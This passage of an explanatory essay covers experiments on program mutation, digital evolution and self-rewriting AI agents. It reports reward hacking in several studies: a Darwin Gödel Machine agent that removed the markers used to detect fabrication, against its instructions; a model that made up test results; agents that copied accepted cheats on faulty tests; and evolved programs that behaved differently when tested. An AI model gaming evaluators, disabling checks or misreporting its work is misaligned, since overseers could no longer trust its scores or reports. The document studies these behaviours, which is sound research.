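If neither starts, both get 0. The game with $d = 3/4$ is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started. The race to build advanced AI is often described as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is one only if $d$ lies between 1/2 and 1 and the damage from the two parties adds up. When $d$ is higher, starting is a mistake even for a party that cares only about itself.

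The last row is a different game, the Stag Hunt. Conitzer thinks it is closer to an argument people sometimes give for going ahead, that somebody else will do it anyway, so we may as well have the benefits. He illustrates it with two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived alone. But a tenant who expects the other to light candles may as well light some too and enjoy the light, because abstaining would not change whether the house burns. He suggests that the tenants could have slipped into this habit after years of lighting candles too small to matter.

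He thinks the truth lies between the two assumptions about damage. Suppose a second process adds a fraction $s$ of the damage done by the first. A party then gains by starting in response to the other whenever $sd$ is less than 1. With $d = 3/2$, two parties who would each be better off if nobody started can therefore keep racing as long as the second process adds less than two-thirds of the damage done by the first.

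The remedies differ too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each party gains 1/4 by breaking a promise not to start, so an agreement needs a penalty larger than that. In the Stag Hunt, neither party wants to start if it is sure that the other will not, so reliable inspection might be enough. Either agreement would need to define clearly what counts as starting, since AI already does part of the work and there may be no obvious starting point.

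The model gives both parties the same $d$, but real laboratories and governments disagree about the danger. In the Stag Hunt, one optimist is enough to prevent the safe outcome. A party that believes $d$ is 1/4 will start regardless of what the other does, and a party that believes it is 3/2 will then do better by joining in. At a workshop in October 2026 organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer's group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. The proposals ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI would not send out probes to take over most of the universe. He concluded that the participants had different scenarios in mind, and that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to estimate $d$.

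## Experiments that mutate and evolve ordinary programs

Lanier thought that small changes usually break a program, and Raymond answered that living things are fragile too, but neither had counted how often such changes cause failure. Researchers have since made random changes to working programs and recorded how many still worked. Others have let programs copy themselves with errors to see what would evolve.

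### How many random changes do harm

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random changes to 22 programs. Fourteen were in practical use, including the search tool grep, the compression program bzip2 and two web servers. Four came from a collection that Siemens researchers built to study software testing, and four were short sorting programs.

Each change copied a randomly chosen piece of code to another place, deleted it or swapped it with another piece. The team changed both source code, which people write, and assembly code, the elementary instructions a processor follows. For each program, they made at least 200 variants with each kind of change, making only one change per variant. They defined mutational robustness as the share of variants that compiled and passed all the program's tests. To avoid inflating the result, they changed only code that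 the tests ran and counted variants with identical compiled code only once.

| Programs | Tests per program | Code that the tests run | Harmless changes, average | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sorting programs | 10 | 100% | 26.7% | 21.2% |
| 4 Siemens programs | 1,608 to 13,494 | 82% to 96% | 29.8% | 21.2% |
| 14 programs in practical use | 5 to 360 | 1% to 71% | 43.7% | 22.1% |

Overall, 36.8% of the changes did no visible harm. The share was highest for the programs in practical use, probably in part because their tests were weaker. In the other two groups, which are better evidence, it was a little under 30%.

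Most of the harmful changes did not cause a crash either. For one sorting program, Schulte and colleagues also tried a test that required only that the program compile and run without crashing. About 85% of the changed versions passed, though only about 27% still sorted correctly. More than half of the changes therefore left a program that ran but gave wrong answers. Lanier had complained that an observer learns nothing from a crash, but a wrong answer can be nearly right, so selection can favor programs whose answers are closer to correct.

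The same paper cites an estimate that, leaving aside mutations that make no difference at all, about 16% of mutations in fruit flies and about 30% in humans and their close relatives are effectively harmless. The standards differ, since a mutation that makes a fly slightly less fertile counts as harmful, while a program that runs slightly slower still passes its tests. Even so, the figures don't support Lanier's contrast between DNA that tolerates small changes and code that doesn't. Raymond was right that biology is rough, but ordinary software is no rougher by this measure.

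The experiments do not refute all of Lanier's argument. He said that evolution needs small changes to have small effects. Many changes in the experiments had no visible effect, but the pass-or-fail tests could not show whether the effects of the remaining changes were small.

### What a passed test leaves out

A mutated program can pass its tests and still be worse than the original. Suppose a random deletion removes the line that rejects a wrong password. If every test logs in with the right password, the mutated program passes. Tests of output also usually don't measure speed, memory use or how easily somebody could modify the program later.

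Weak tests can inflate the share of changes that appear harmless. At the assembly level, 90% of changes to tiff, an image-handling program, passed ten tests that ran only 15% of its code. But using more tests does not always lower the share. For an audio encoder, 22% of changes passed a set of ten tests and 72% passed a different set of forty, perhaps because the larger set ran more code without checking its results closely.

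Schulte and colleagues therefore inspected 35 of the harmless variants of a sorting program by hand and found that all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed, ten changed internal values that did not matter, and six did unnecessary work. The rest had changes such as a redundant condition or a missing optimisation. This check was possible because the program was simple, and nobody can inspect a web browser in the same way.

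Variants that pass the same tests can also differ in useful ways. The team planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, all of which the original tests could not detect. For each program, they then made 5,000 variants that passed those tests, and checked whether any had fixed a bug by chance. Together, the variants fixed 12 of the 55 bugs, usually by changing code elsewhere in the program. But only 207 of the 55,000 variants fixed anything, or about one in 270. Harmless changes are common, but few of them are useful, even in a program with known bugs.

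### Why errors die out

The dissertation *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution* proposes that existing software has this tolerance because it is a product of evolution. Code that could not survive programmers' mistakes and hasty edits would have disappeared. But short textbook sorting programs, which have little such history, tolerate random changes almost as well as the Siemens programs do.

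Petke, Clark and Langdon (2021), in *Software Robustness*, offer a more general explanation, which is that computing discards information. Adding 3 and 5 gives 8, and so does adding 2 and 6. If an error turns the first pair into the second, no later step can detect it. They argue that an error can vanish only if later code loses information in this way, and that the more information that code loses, the more likely the error is to vanish.

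In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) tested how quickly errors disappear. He used genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombining parts of the more successful ones, to evolve ten programs that calculate the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). Each program was a tree of simple operations that passed their results upwards to a single output. He then changed one intermediate result at a time, adding 1 or replacing it with a random number. He did this 9.7 million times, and 99.7% of the test outputs did not change.

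Large errors disappeared about as fast as small ones. The share of errors still present fell exponentially with the number of operations above them, typically dropping 100-fold over 14 to 23 levels. Some disappeared when the program multiplied them by zero. Most of the others stopped at a function that returned the same default value with or without the error.

These programs are unusually favorable to the theory, though. Langdon let them evolve for 1,000 generations with no size limit, and they accumulated enormous amounts of code that had little effect on their output. About 7.5% of the places he disturbed in the smallest tree, which had 771 operations, could affect an output, compared with only about 0.1% in the largest, which had 131,159. His trees also did nothing except return a number. A program that sends payments or deletes files as it runs can do damage long before an error reaches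 its final output.

The same process hides faults from testers, so software that absorbs errors well is harder to test. Langdon estimated that in programs like his, a check has to be within about five to seven levels of an error to catch it most of the time. Some changes that look harmless may do harm later with different inputs.

### Ten changes at once

If a share $s$ of single changes is harmless and their effects are independent, the chance that $k$ changes made together are all harmless is $s^k$. For ten changes with $s = 0.3$,

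$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.0000059,$$

or about 6 in a million. Testing after every change makes an enormous difference. Each harmless change then takes $1/s$ attempts on average, so $k$ of them take $k/s$.

| Number of changes | Chance of surviving all at once | Attempts needed, all at once | Attempts needed, testing after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9% | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 410 | 17 |
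| 10 | 6 in a million | 170,000 | 33 |
| 20 | 3 in 100 billion | 29 billion | 67 |

Evolution therefore has to proceed in small steps, with selection between them. Schulte and colleagues did this with a sorting program of fewer than 200 lines of assembly code. They kept 100 variants at every step, made one random change to each and discarded any variant that failed the tests. After 250 steps they still had 100 working programs, each 250 changes away from the original. At $s = 0.3$, a lineage would need about 830 attempts to accumulate 250 changes one at a time, but more than $10^{130}$ attempts to make them all at once.

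The surviving programs also became more robust, because a variant that tolerates changes is more likely to have descendants that pass. Some of the improvement came from useless padding, but robustness still rose slightly when the researchers kept the programs from growing.

Independence is only an approximation. A program might have two copies of the same safety check, so that deleting either is harmless but deleting both is not. In other cases a second change repairs the damage done by the first. Schulte and colleagues did not know how many variants with several untested changes would survive, and the true rate for ten changes could be well above or below 6 in a million. The main result does not depend on the exact figure, because even at $s = 0.5$ only about one in a thousand variants with ten changes would survive.

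### Tierra and Avida

In the experiments described so far, researchers copied the programs, but in about 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program that copied itself. He released it into Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for processing time and memory. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that mutations produced a variety of descendants, some parasitic and others symbiotic.

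Ray's original program was 80 instructions long. One kind of parasite had only 45 because it had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. It could reproduce faster than its host, but it could not survive without hosts. Ray had not designed or rewarded parasites. They spread because a short program takes less time to copy.

Avida, a later system, also rewards programs for doing calculations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to test whether random mutation and selection could produce a complicated ability. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program that could only copy itself. The program had 50 instructions, 35 of them blank. Copying introduced about 0.2 errors per program, and each new program replaced another, so the population stayed the same size.

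A program received extra processing time if it could perform any of nine logic functions. The simplest doubled the program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, increased it 32-fold. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and marks every position where they match. Avida had only one logic instruction, and a program had to use it at least five times, in coordination with other instructions, to perform EQU.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
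|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more variants, an average of about 21 million each compared with 12 million. Programs that evolved EQU reused code that already performed simpler functions. Evolving EQU required some reward for simpler functions, though no particular one was essential.

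Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent. EQU appeared at the 111th step; 103 of the steps were single mutations, six were double and two were triple. The calculation above would predict this pattern, although double mutations were uncommon to begin with. Eighteen steps were harmful when they occurred. The one immediately before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half, but when the researchers undid it in the successful program, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a harmful step of this kind.

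Lanier had called evolution brilliant at optimising and stupid at strategising. In Avida, evolution could get past a single harmful step, but it never reached a distant goal without intermediate rewards. The researchers in effect supplied the strategy when they chose those rewards.

### Copying from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a program that a person had written, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes. Its main experiment had 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a language with only ten instructions, and did not score the programs or give them a task. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps and split it in half again. Since the instructions could overwrite any part of the joined program, each half could change the other.

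In 40% of runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners took over the population within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. Only three in 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, so a copier present from the start could explain few of the later takeovers. The team concluded that self-copying arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

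A follow-up from the same Google group has revised that conclusion. In 2024 the researchers could detect copiers only after the copiers had taken over, when the population suddenly became easy to compress. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) instead tested individual programs for copying, and compared the original process with generating programs at random.

| How the programs arose | Programs tested before the first copier, on average |
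|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs rewriting one another in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the distance from a byte in one program to the byte at the same position in its partner. With a suitable mix of bytes, copiers arose much faster by chance than through interaction, though they still needed interaction to spread.

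Chance can produce a copier in this language because a copier can be very simple. One program in 29 million is roughly as rare as a given sequence of three bytes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a language called SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, and no copiers appeared in billions of executions. The shortest copier they could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. If only that exact sequence of 25 bytes worked, a random program would match it about once in $10^{60}$ attempts. Other sequences would presumably work too, but evidently too few for one to appear in the experiments. The obstacle was producing the first copier, since copiers did take over when the researchers inserted one by hand.

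Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, tested whether random programs could evolve to perform a task as well as copy themselves. They used 524,288 programs of 32 bytes, written in the instructions of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. They divided the programs among 32 areas and gave each area a different polynomial to calculate. A program that calculated correctly was more likely to be paired with another program, but it still had to copy itself.

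The first copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions and displaced programs that could solve the tasks. Later copiers used a built-in instruction that moves a whole block of memory. This method took only a few bytes and left room for calculation. The number of solved tasks then rose, and some populations could eventually calculate cubic polynomials.

Progress depended on occasional exchange between areas, because the programs needed useful parts that had evolved for other tasks. Without exchange, they solved nothing harder than linear functions. When 5% of meetings were open to partners from any area, solutions to easy tasks became starting points for harder ones, but a rate of 50% was much worse. Giving the entire population one task did not help. Smoothing the score by rewarding nearly right answers made no measurable difference, which counts against the smoothness argument.

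In some runs, the programs also evolved to behave differently during tests. The researchers had penalised long calculations during testing but not during copying. One of the processor's memory cells held the input during a test and zero at other times. Some programs evolved to check that cell and stop early if it was not zero, which saved steps in the test without preventing them from copying themselves later. Programs of 32 bytes have no intentions, so this is a clear case of selection alone producing test-dependent behaviour.

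### Friendly worlds and low ceilings

These results partly support Dyson, who thought that faulty code was bringing the digital world to life. Copying errors supplied the variation that Avida's programs needed to evolve. Dyson was also right about matching by shape. In Avida, a jump instruction finds its destination by a matching pattern of instructions rather than a numbered address, and Lenski and colleagues note that this method tolerates mutations better.

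But the designers had to build that tolerance in. In the language of the 2024 experiment, 246 of the 256 possible bytes do nothing or almost nothing when run, so random code seldom breaks. In the Z80 experiments, an instruction that pointed outside the available memory was redirected to a place inside it. Every program could also overwrite its partner, and copying depended on this. An ordinary operating system stops a program that tries to write into another program's memory. Dyson's lousy code would face much harsher conditions on the open Internet.

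None of these worlds has produced unlimited growth in complexity either. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Tierra's evolution as interesting but limited, and they leave open how much complexity their own system could produce. In Avida, a program that could perform all nine functions had no others to be rewarded for. Cicala and colleagues acknowledge that their programs could learn only so much, and they attribute this to the 32-byte limit and the lack of any way for programs to cooperate. Their programs solved more of the hard tasks when the researchers did the copying for them, because the code for copying no longer took up space.

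A larger memory and a longer list of tasks would raise these ceilings, but somebody would have to provide them. The experiments were also short by biological standards. Each Avida population ran for the equivalent of about 16,000 generations and tried some ten million variants, out of more than $10^{70}$ possible programs of the original length. This search was too small to establish a permanent limit for blind evolution, and it is weak evidence about a system in which a language model reads the code and proposes the changes.

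## Experiments with AI systems that rewrite software, including their own

Most random mutations fail to improve a program because they are unrelated to its faults. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to generate changes instead. Given a program, a language model can produce a possible explanation for why it is slow or wrong and suggest a specific change. Most of these systems improve programs written for other purposes, but a few rewrite their own code. All of them depend on an *evaluator*, the test or scoring program used to choose which changed version to keep.

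### The propose-and-score loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the version of the loop that Google DeepMind built. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database, plus a few other good programs as inspiration.
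2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, along with instructions.
3. A language model replies with edits to the parent.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the result, starting with cheap tests so that faulty programs drop out early.
5. It stores promising programs with their scores, and these can become parents in later rounds.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as a loop that mimics natural selection, in which the language model supplies the variation and the evaluator acts as the fitness function. Unlike random mutations, the model's edits are informed, so one edit can contain several changes that work only together. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used small models and needed millions. AlphaEvolve also gets better results with a stronger model.

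Selection still matters because the model's proposals are often bad. The database also keeps a variety of programs, because a program that scores poorly now may contain an idea that is useful later.

The loop does not have to be recursive. A system that speeds up a sorting program is no better at programming afterwards.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether each change helped.

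The experiment started with one coding agent, a language model with a small program that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chose an agent from its archive. A second model, OpenAI's o1, read the records of a task the agent had failed and suggested a general improvement. The agent then tried to make this change to its own code. If the modified agent could still edit code, the system added it to the archive.

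An agent with score $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) and $n$ working offspring had a chance of becoming a parent proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

The rule makes an agent more likely to be chosen if it has a high score or few working offspring. For example, an agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working offspring is about as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth of the tasks and has none.

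Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix real problems in open-source software, and in Polyglot, it has to complete exercises in several programming languages. They compared the full system with three restricted versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
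| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative for recursive self-improvement. Even when the starting agent made every change, the score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents do the rewriting added another 11, so most of the improvement did not depend on recursion. The comparison is not quite fair, because the full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the restricted versions in the third and last rows cost about $10,000 each.

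A more direct sign that the agents got better at modifying agents is that 51% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every change. The brittleness under edits that Lanier described still matters a lot, because even with a language model choosing the changes, about half of the new agents could no longer edit code. These failures did little damage because the parent agents were still in the archive.

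The Polyglot figures in the table come from a small set of tasks, and choosing the best of many agents on a small set favours agents that scored well by luck. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%. Three repeated runs on the small set gave similar results, averaging 40.7%.

The system rewrote the agent's tools and working methods. For example, it added a way to edit a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and a step in which a model chose the best of several attempts. It did not change the language model's weights, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parent agents and deciding which agents to keep. Zhang and colleagues left those rules fixed partly because evolving them too would have taken far more computing power.

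The experiments did not establish whether the gains would have levelled off in a longer run. But a human-designed agent using the same language model solved 51% of the same SWE-bench tasks, so the system had roughly matched what programmers could get out of that model. On Polyglot, replacing OpenAI's o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised its score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger gain than 80 rounds of rewriting had produced. The rewritten agent scored only 33.3% with the same Claude model. On SWE-bench, the improvements carried over to a different model much better. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rewritten agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

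### AlphaEvolve

One of AlphaEvolve's results helped to train its successor, although AlphaEvolve does not rewrite itself. Its best-known discovery is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record, set in 1969. The saving is larger for big matrices, because a program can split them into blocks and apply the method repeatedly. Six levels of splitting reduce the number of multiplications by about 12%.

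Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. They note that many of the matched answers are probably already optimal, which would leave no room for improvement.

The most relevant result comes from AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models. It found a 23% speedup for a low-level routine that Google uses to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve had therefore improved the process that makes its own language model. But halving the training time in steps of 1% would take 69 such improvements, and the easy ones would presumably come first.

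In each run, people fixed the language models, the evaluator and the loop itself. The system took over much of the search for solutions, but people still had to define what counted as a solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for software that computes on encrypted data. A programmer provided instructions, example code and the evaluator, and only correct programs with high scores went back into the database.

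### The successors

Researchers have since loosened several of the Darwin Gödel Machine's restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how its whole line of descendants performs. This addresses a weakness, because an agent that is good at coding may be poor at producing better agents. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) identifies Hyperagents (2026) as a further step, because that system can also modify its procedure for making modifications. Its developers reported gains in more than one field.

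| System | What it rewrites | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program for some other task | The language models, the evaluator and the loop |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and working methods | The language model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The language model and the benchmark |
| Live-SWE-Agent | Its tools, during a task | The language model |
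| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the procedure for changing it | The language model |

Hyperagents is the strongest example of recursion among these systems because it removes the restriction on the modification procedure. All five systems leave the language model's weights unchanged, so they can make better use of the model but cannot remove its limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls Hyperagents "fully open-ended", which describes what its design permits and does not show that its gains will continue indefinitely.

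The technique has spread beyond Google. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, has announced that AlphaEvolve is now generally available to the company's cloud customers. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source alternative that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Thirteen million lines of proof

Most of the programs in these experiments are too small to test Lanier's claim that software becomes unmanageable as it grows, but a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does test it. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected it would take years to translate the proof into code a computer could check.

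In August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Claude model formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, as Anthropic announced the following month. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, occasionally told them what to prioritize. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics or Lean code during the run except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents did build on an existing library of human-written proofs and adapted 106 files from two other projects.

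The final theorem relies on 29,511 theorems that build on one another, and an error in any of them could invalidate the proof. If each had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. The agents also took less than two weeks to pass the 10 million lines that Lanier once predicted as a limit.

The agents' success depended on how people had organised the work. In earlier attempts, agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, reports that they also duplicated one another's work. The successful run used the Prove2Me platform, which kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which. Agents used the map to decide what to prove next, and could assume a theorem was true while other agents were still working on its proof.

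The agents also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The agent that had approved it rechecked its reasoning, found that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation, and prepared a correction. Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma, but agents could have wasted a lot of time looking for one.

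The run produced about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write. This output would cost $240,000 at the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for its newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model later reproduced the proof. They took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is almost nine times as fast as the original run, but the team was also much larger, so the speed-up does not measure how much the model had improved.

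The evidence better supports Lanier's claim that large programs are hard to change. When the team moved the original proof to a newer version of Lean and its library, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair. About two-fifths of the theorem statements repeated statements elsewhere, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The agents had taken the same kinds of shortcuts as human programmers. But the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, considered such proofs "robust enough to be built upon".

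### Why a proof checker is such a good evaluator

Lean can immediately reject a false step, however convincing it looks. It also shows which step failed, so an agent can work on that step alone. Thousands of agents can therefore submit bad attempts and still produce a reliable proof, as long as Lean keeps those attempts out.

Tests are weaker than proofs because they check only some cases. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years. A proof can cover every pair in a few lines, but only if somebody has stated exactly what the program should do. This is easy for addition and for Fermat's theorem, but nobody has a complete specification of a good web browser or a helpful AI assistant. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had helped its engineers finish large software migrations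 that would otherwise have been infeasible. This shows that agents can do valuable work without a proof checker, although the engineers had to find another way to decide whether the result was right.

Proof checkers can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a very short, bogus proof of the theorem. For the Claude proof, the team recompiled every theorem, built the whole proof as a single project and also ran it through nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, so a false proof would have to get past both checkers. Most software has only one set of tests, and a system under pressure to pass them has a reason to look for their faults.

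### Cheating on the evaluator

Cheating means getting a high score from an evaluator without doing the intended task. Researchers also call it reward hacking.

In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model sometimes claimed to have run a test when it had not, and made up the results. Zhang and colleagues spent 150 rounds trying to evolve agents that would stop doing this. An agent's code recorded markers whenever it used a tool, and the evaluator treated markers in the model's text as a sign of fabrication. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications because its code no longer recorded the markers, which left the evaluator unable to detect fabrication. The instructions had said not to change the markers. Among the agents the researchers described that did not disable the check, the best scored 1.67.

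The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that the agents cheated more often when the functions were visible. In the main experiments, the o1 model that suggested improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so it could in principle have leaked the answers. The researchers inspected the agents' changes by hand and found no sign of this. The agents also improved on a benchmark they had not trained on, which suggests that much of the improvement was genuine.

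Cheating matters more in a self-rewriting system than in a single test because a higher score makes an agent more likely to be chosen as a parent. If its number of existing offspring stays the same, an agent that inflates its score from 30% to 60% becomes about six times as likely to be chosen. Its offspring inherit the cheat in their code and may then get credit for improvements that do not exist.

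Work on AI itself is vulnerable in the same way. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, point out that an agent judged by a single test score can raise it by tampering with the evaluation instead of improving the model. Models differ in how often they take such shortcuts. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, and at least one never took them.

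Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that adding hidden tests did little to improve the detection of cheating on programming problems. A language model acting as a judge was very effective at detecting it in clear-cut cases. This doesn't show that a judge would work in unclear cases, or that detecting cheating is enough to stop it.

### How cheating spreads between agents

For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. Their instructions were not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

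When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33% cheated, even though there was no earlier code to read. He traced most of the difference to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw a cheat labelled as accepted cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

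That comparison alone could be misleading, because some problems may be easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record and varied how many there were.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

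Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests two explanations: an accepted cheat looks like permission, and any cheat shows how to pass. The second would explain why rejected cheats still spread, since their code remains visible.

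Timing also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already labelled as accepted. This suggests keeping doubtful work out of the shared record until somebody has checked it, though Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat would stop the spread.

He also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, a relative increase of about 40% a round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of the growth may have come from agents seeing honest teammates fail, which also led some of them to cheat.

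### Is this natural selection?

Within one problem, the spread of cheating in Vaid's experiments meets the conditions for natural selection. The population has to be the agents' methods for dealing with the faulty test, because the agents did not reproduce and their weights did not change. These methods varied, and the cheats spread faster than the honest ones. They were also inherited in a loose sense, since an agent that saw a cheat tended to cheat too, even when it wrote its own code.

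The inherited cheating was short-lived, however. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem. The cheat spread quickly but did not develop into anything more capable, and it largely disappeared when the agents moved on, so it resembled an epidemic more than evolution.

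It could last longer if developers stored accepted work in a permanent memory or trained new models on it. Vaid leaves open what would happen then. The Darwin Gödel Machine already has this more durable inheritance, because each new agent starts with its parent's code. Its researchers caught the agent with the perfect score by reading what it had changed, which is feasible for a run of 150 agents that each make one modification.

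## Human-centred design and the evidence on human supervision

A researcher can read what 150 agents changed, but 150 million agents change more than anyone can read. Lanier's second brake, human-centred design, therefore has to keep people in control of software that does far more than they can check line by line.

### Lanier on responsibility and power

In 2000, Lanier made the moral claim that whatever happens will be the responsibility of individual people who do specific things. He also predicted that people would stay in control in all the likely versions of a robot takeover, "for better or for worse". The moral claim can hold even if the prediction fails, just as the company that owns a dam is responsible for a flood even if nobody can stop the water.

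Lanier argued that people who believe in autonomous machines give up control they still have. In the Turing test, a computer passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. Lanier pointed out that a computer could also pass because the judge had become less discerning, and he thought this was already happening with credit scores. Americans borrowed money they didn't need in order to look good to very simple programs, and they kept trusting the programs even as bankruptcies became widespread.

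Lanier had a separate fear about power, because computers let people make a fortune in months instead of decades, which leaves those who are good at getting rich much more time to get richer. If the wealth of the richest grows by 10% a year and everyone else's by 3%, both groups gain, but the ratio between them rises about sevenfold in 30 years. Lanier imagined that the richest might eventually buy something close to immortality, while bad software kept it too expensive for everyone else. All this could happen without any machine escaping human control. Human-centred design could even make it worse, because a powerful tool that does exactly what its owner wants adds to the owner's power.

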